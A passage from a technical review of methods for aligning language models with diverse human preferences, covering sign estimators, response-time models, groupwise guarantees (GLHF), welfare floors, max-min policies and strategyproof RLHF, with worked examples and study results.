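Aouad and colleagues collect no extra data. They keep one anonymous comparison per question and assume instead that disagreement is symmetric. Each user's utility gap between two answers is the average gap plus a personal deviation, and a deviation of any size is as likely to favour one answer as the other. (They state the condition for each answer's utility separately, but their proof uses it for the gap.)

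Under this assumption, an answer wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher average utility. If the average gap is zero, the deviations cancel and the win rate is exactly one half. Raising the average gap raises every user's chance of choosing the better answer, which pushes that answer's win rate above one half.

Pooled training can get the order wrong even when the majority is right on every pair, as in the earlier example with three groups. Aouad and colleagues show that when the reward is linear and the feature differences follow a bell curve, pooled training weights each user by the average variance of that user's choices, so users with more predictable choices count less.

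The sign estimator changes only the loss function. It picks the reward whose ranking agrees with the most recorded choices, however large the reward gaps are. Average utility agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other reward can agree with more choices. Counting agreements gives a step function with no slope for training to follow, so in practice training uses a smooth approximation that is gradually sharpened. The usual convex substitutes would bring back the bias of pooled training.

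For linear utilities, and under some further conditions on the data, the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The method recovers the vector's direction but not its length. This is enough to find the right family of policies under a KL penalty, but not to determine which penalty weight produces which policy. For nonlinear utilities, the method recovers only the order of the answers, while under a KL limit the sizes of the utility gaps between them also matter.

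Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulations of real survey participants. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The test did not require the twins' disagreements to be symmetric. The angle error was 63° under pooled training and about 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the twins' deviations by 12, that share was 18.2% under pooled training and 11.2% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also beat a method that tracked individual users and sorted them into groups.

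The sign estimator would not help in the 30/70 population, because it follows the majority and ranks b first. It assumes that users deviate symmetrically from the average gap, but here the average gap is 0.16, and 30% of users deviate from it by +0.84 and 70% by −0.36. A small group with a lot at stake always produces this asymmetry, so the assumption fails in the cases where pooling does the most damage. The evidence from the twins suggests that symmetry may still be a good approximation for ordinary questions about helpfulness.

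### Response times, and a comparison of the methods

People tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from a single anonymous choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold, and the drift is faster when the utility gap is larger. If we ignore the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the 30/70 population at β = 4.6, minority users would take less than half as long as majority users on average, so their choices would stand out for their speed.

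Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to average utility if everyone has the same threshold, even when the developer doesn't know that threshold. The estimate worked well on laboratory choices between payments at different dates. Standard alignment datasets do not record response times, and with long chatbot answers, annotators would spend much of the response time reading.

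| Method | Data from each annotator | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic scores (Aiyer and Shao) | Order log(1/Δ) answers to one question | Independent repeats, one known β | Order by average utility |
| Russian roulette (Aiyer and Shao) | A few answers on average, sometimes many | Same | Same, but needs more users |
| Variance correction (Shirali and colleagues) | Two linked answers | Moderate disagreement | An approximation to average utility |
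| Unanimous panels (Shirali and colleagues) | One answer and the annotator's type | Known, equally common types | Average utility |
| Sign estimator (Aouad and colleagues) | One anonymous answer | Symmetric disagreement | Order by average utility |
| Response times (Echenique and colleagues) | One anonymous answer and its timing | One decision threshold for everyone | Average utility |

Every method in the table assumes that people share the same β or something equivalent, so none can correct the hidden weight that β gives to consistent annotators.

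A developer could first ask a few hundred annotators the same questions twice, which costs less than any of them. If people contradict themselves on a pair of answers about as often as they disagree with one another, τ is close to zero, everyone has about the same chance of choosing each answer, and the pooled order for that pair is probably right. Annotators who remember their first answer would make τ look larger than it is, so memory could cause a false alarm but could not hide real differences between annotators.

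## Which users bear the loss, and does serving groups differently reduce it?

A policy with a high average utility can still give some users no utility. In the 30/70 population, always giving answer a is best on average, at 0.30, but the 70% who prefer b then get no utility. Always giving b, as pooled training does at β = 4.6, gives the other 30% no utility. Distortion compares averages over the whole population, so it doesn't show which users lose. Even NLHF, which has the best possible population-wide bound, F(β), doesn't guarantee any utility to any particular group.

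If the model could tell the two groups apart, it could give a to the first and b to the second. Average utility would rise to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which no single answer can match, and neither group would get a worse answer because of the other. Chatbots with user accounts often have information that could help them tell groups apart, such as custom instructions, settings and a memory of earlier conversations.

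### One policy for overlapping groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth (October 2026), introduces the method Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). Before training, the developer lists the groups, which may overlap. Each user makes one comparison, and the developer knows which groups that user belongs to. The trained policy can give different lotteries to users with different memberships, as long as every lottery stays within the KL limit.

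Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed lottery for its members within the limit. This distortion can fall below 1 because the policy can treat members of the same group differently if they also belong to other groups.

The developer cannot simply run NLHF on each group, because the groups overlap. A 50-year-old woman belongs to "women", "over 45" and "everyone", which may favour different answers, but she can receive only one lottery. Training a separate policy for each combination of memberships would leave too little data for each policy, since five groups allow up to 32 combinations and twenty allow about a million.

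GLHF instead keeps one lottery for each group, called a specialist, and gives each specialist a weight. A user receives a weighted average of the specialists for her groups. After she compares two answers, GLHF makes two adjustments:

1. Each of her specialists shifts probability from the losing answer to the winning one. If this takes the lottery outside the KL limit, GLHF moves it back to the nearest permitted lottery.
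2. A specialist gains weight if her choice suggests that it would have served her better than the mixture did, and loses weight if her choice suggests the opposite.

The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds.

A group could be badly served if some other lottery beats its specialist, or if the specialist beats the mixture that its members receive. The first adjustment limits one of these advantages and the second limits the other, so no permitted lottery beats the final policy by much in comparisons averaged over any group. NLHF ensures this for the population as a whole, while GLHF ensures it for every group at once. The linearisation lemma then applies within each group, so with enough data every group's distortion is at most F(β). The developer doesn't need to know β or the group sizes. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can guarantee lower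 distortion.

The number of groups hardly affects how much data GLHF needs, but the constants in the proof are large. With four answers, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, the formula gives roughly 190,000 comparisons per group. That is enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no rival lottery wins more than 55% of its comparisons with the policy.

Bounds for overlapping groups don't necessarily carry over to the population. Suppose three equally large sets of users all value x at 1 and y at 0. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. If the policy gives x only to the second set, each group has an average utility of 0.5 and a distortion of 2. The population average is only 1/3, for a distortion of 3, because the second set counts in both groups. The developer can prevent this by adding a group that contains everyone.

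### When a group's members share a favourite

A group's guarantee is much better if its members want the same answer. Define a user's shortfall as the utility of their favourite answer minus the utility they get. Shortfalls also lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between two answers' shortfalls is the gap between their utilities with the sign reversed. So the linearisation lemma applies to shortfalls too. Let q be the group's best permitted lottery. If the policy π wins at least half of its comparisons with q within the group, then

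average shortfall under π ≤ F(β) × average shortfall under q.

If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit lets the policy give it every time, the shortfall under q is zero. The shortfall under π must then be zero too, so the distortion is 1 at any β.

Approximate agreement also helps. For example, at β = 4.6, a group's members might average 0.80 if each got their own favourite and 0.75 under the best single lottery. That lottery falls short by 0.05, so the policy falls short by at most 0.12 and members average at least 0.68. The group's distortion is then at most 1.10, compared with the general bound of 2.35.

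In the 30/70 population, each group has a benchmark shortfall of zero, but the shortfall for the whole population is 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14, which is too large for this argument to improve on F(β). The benefit therefore depends on whether the groups a developer can observe match differences in what people want. Even then, the guarantee covers only the group's average, so someone with unusual tastes for her age group can still get answers she dislikes.

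### Tests on coffee and on answers about the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from a public tasting, where people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and simulated one comparison for each taster used in training, with the higher-rated coffee winning. The analysis covered 3,369 tasters in six groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The reference policy served each coffee equally often, and under a KL limit of 0.5, a policy could serve any one coffee at most about 73% of the time.

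The second study used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human raters. The model rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while adopting sixteen personas. Brodkey and colleagues combined these ratings into artificial respondents and analysed 1,497 of them.

The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs, for respondents outside the training data.

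| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The worst-served coffee group got about 93% of its benchmark under GLHF and 78% under NLHF. Running the same algorithm with a single group removed nearly all of the gain, so the improvement came from serving groups differently.

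In the coffee study, NLHF left the worst-served group worse off than a uniform choice did, because older people, women and less expert tasters had preferences that ran against those of the population. NLHF moved towards the coffees that most people liked, which raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, whereas a uniform choice favours no group. Relaxing the KL limit improved NLHF's result for the population but worsened it for those three groups. The uniform choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were false, and it gave them a third of the time.

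GLHF protected these groups without lowering average utility. Distortion across all coffee tasters was 0.992 under GLHF and 1.005 under NLHF.

In these tests the simulated choices contained no errors, so F(β) was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With random errors at β = 4, the worst-group figure for coffee was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF, both well below the F of 2.07.

The simulated comparisons limit what we can learn from these results. Nobody chose between two coffees, so the data contain none of the fatigue, habit or misunderstanding that affects real annotators. Brodkey and colleagues also assumed that a step from 2 to 3 matters as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that each step matters equally to everyone. They chose the groups after looking at preferences in a reserved sample, partly to include groups that disagreed with the majority, and they had explored the coffee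 data earlier. If a developer picked groups without this information, those groups might gain less. The methods tested against GLHF ignored group membership, so the study shows the value of using it but not that GLHF uses it better than other group-aware methods.

### Decisions that everyone shares

GLHF can't help when a single decision affects everybody. A rule for allocating kidneys, for example, can't give the same kidney to a different recipient for each voter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how one policy distributes gains and losses among the people it affects.

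They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Every question offers two options, and α is the list of differences between their features. If the policy picks the first option with probability P, its impact vector is

ψ = the average over questions of α(P − ½).

Let θₙ be the list of person n's feature weights. That person's welfare, measured as the gain over tossing a coin on every question, is θₙ · ψ, the sum of the products of matching entries in θₙ and the impact vector ψ. A policy therefore affects people's welfare only through its impact vector. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the policy with the highest average welfare is a standard linear optimisation problem.

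Suppose a chatbot chooses between a detailed and a brief answer on half of its questions, and between a warm and a neutral answer on the other half. Ann gives detail a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1. Bob gives detail −1 and warmth 0.5. If the chatbot always chooses the detailed answer and the warm one, its impact vector is (0.25, 0.25). Ann's welfare is 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and Bob's is −0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125. This policy has the highest average welfare, but it leaves Bob worse off than choosing answers by coin toss would.

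A developer can prevent this by setting a floor, such as requiring that nobody's welfare fall below zero. Welfare is linear in the impact vector, so each floor cuts off part of the shape with a flat boundary and the problem stays linear. The table compares several policies that always give the warm answer.

| Policy | Share of detailed answers | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.31 |
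| Highest average with a floor of zero | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follow a randomly drawn person | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Raise the lower welfare as far as possible | 42% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Serve each person separately | 100% for Ann, 0% for Bob | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The floor lowers average welfare by a fifth in this example. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here Bob's weight becomes twice Ann's, so Ann's gain from detail and Bob's loss cancel out. The weighted sum is then the same for any share of detailed answers, just as it is the same with or without the coin toss in Diamond's objection, and only the floor sets the share at 75%.

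The policy therefore still maximises a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the weights depend on who would otherwise be harmed, not on a prior judgement about whose welfare matters more. They change if anyone's preferences or the mix of questions changes.

### Maximising the worst group's reward

Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the max-min policy, in the fourth row of the table. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models when group membership is unknown. It alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group, then trains a single policy to maximise the reward of whichever group has the least.

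RLHF with a single reward model provably leaves a gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a policy trained only for that group. The lower bound on this gap is larger for small groups and for groups with distinctive preferences. But any shared policy, including a utilitarian one, leaves such a gap when groups want incompatible things.

In one experiment, a majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored the preference for brevity. Short, positive reviews would have suited both groups, so a utilitarian who knew each group's utilities accurately would have chosen them too. In a case like this, protecting the minority need not reduce average utility.

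A max-min policy can greatly lower average utility when interests conflict. Suppose 99% of users value answer x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 1% value x at 0 and y at 0.01. The policy gives x only about 1% of the time, because it equalizes the two groups' utilities and the small group can never get more than 0.01. Average utility is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 if the policy always gave x. GLHF compares each group with its own best achievable result, so a group with little to gain cannot hold back the others, but it needs to know who belongs to each group.

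Max-min also depends on each group's zero point, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the least. In the 30/70 population, the max-min policy gives a with probability 1/6, so that both groups get 0.17. If we add 1 to both of the minority's utilities, the majority always has less than the minority, so the max-min policy always gives b. A developer therefore needs comparable units and a zero point that means the same for every group. The floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues set at the coin-toss level avoids this problem because it compares each person only with themselves.

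### Strategic answers

Rules that favour the least satisfied annotator give annotators a reason to exaggerate, as the example from Park and colleagues showed. In an earlier version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues thought misreporting was not a major issue for current chatbots, but expected it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic annotator can push average welfare almost to zero when nearly the maximum was available. In the paper's example, the training method learns a reward function for each annotator and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. One annotator disagrees strongly with all the others and causes the loss by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. The paper also proves that annotators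 can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best average welfare, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Following one annotator gives an average of 0.1, while the compromise gives 0.99.

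They propose their own compromise, which takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature. Someone already above the median can't move it by claiming an even higher weight. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates of each person's weights are uncertain. Under further assumptions, including that policies can vary each feature independently, it approaches the best average welfare as annotators and comparisons increase, but not for every population. If 30% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 70% give it −0.2, the average weight is 0.16 but the median is −0.2, so the method follows the majority and penalizes a feature that would raise average welfare.

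Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain exact strategyproofness by ignoring how strongly people feel. The developer can decide each question by a vote or by random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one participant drawn anew for each question. Participants gain nothing by exaggerating under either rule, because only the direction of a preference counts. Random dictatorship doesn't require the developer to store a model of each participant, because a single model with suitably random answers can reproduce its welfare effects, exactly or as closely as desired.

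Ordinary RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. Suppose a model answers with the probabilities of the fitted Bradley–Terry model, without further training towards the highest reward, and the training questions match the ones users ask. Then everyone's welfare is the same as if the developer had drawn an annotator for each question and copied their choice, errors included. This is random dictatorship if annotators make no errors and each has the same influence on every question. If they make errors, they can gain by answering more decisively than they feel.

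This kind of manipulation mostly benefits people with weak preferences. In the 30/70 population at β = 4.6, an honest majority annotator picks b 71.5% of the time and could raise that to 100%. A minority annotator already picks a 99% of the time and has almost no room to exaggerate. Average utility is 0.22 with honest answers, as under preference matching, but if the majority always picks b, the model gives a only 30% of the time and the average falls to 0.19. Random errors help a developer detect strong preferences only if annotators don't suppress those errors on purpose.

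### What random dictatorship cost in four datasets

In the worst case, which resembles the 30/70 population, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on human choices from four areas. They estimated each participant's feature weights from that person's own comparisons and weighted everyone equally in the total. The last column follows from their results. On a question where 80% of participants agree with the utilitarian choice, random dictatorship makes that choice 80% of the time and gets 60% of the possible gain over a coin toss. The share of the gain lost on each question is twice the share of participants who disagree, and the overall loss is the average across questions, with more weight on those where more average welfare is at stake.

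| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Participants who agree with the utilitarian choice, weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 92% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 87% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 85% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 79% |

The worst case did not arise in any of these datasets. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how much each one mattered. These percentages measure gains over a coin toss, so they cannot be compared with the distortions from the coffee study, where the lowest rating counted as zero utility.

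In the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, the utilitarian policy, RLHF and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this drop came from a few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off.

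The estimates for individuals are more reliable in some datasets than in others. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model correctly predicted 88% of held-out choices about kidneys and 75% about chatbot answers, but only 60% about trolley problems. Some of the apparent disagreement in the trolley data is therefore probably error, which would make the 41.8% loss estimate too high. The estimates also implicitly weight people by β, since those who choose more consistently appear to have more at stake.

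Such errors matter more for floors than for averages, because one person's estimated weights can make a floor change the policy for everyone. A few careless answers may make an annotator appear badly harmed by the policy. Setting floors for groups instead, as Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest, averages out much of the error. But a group floor, like GLHF's guarantee, still allows some members of the group to lose a great deal.
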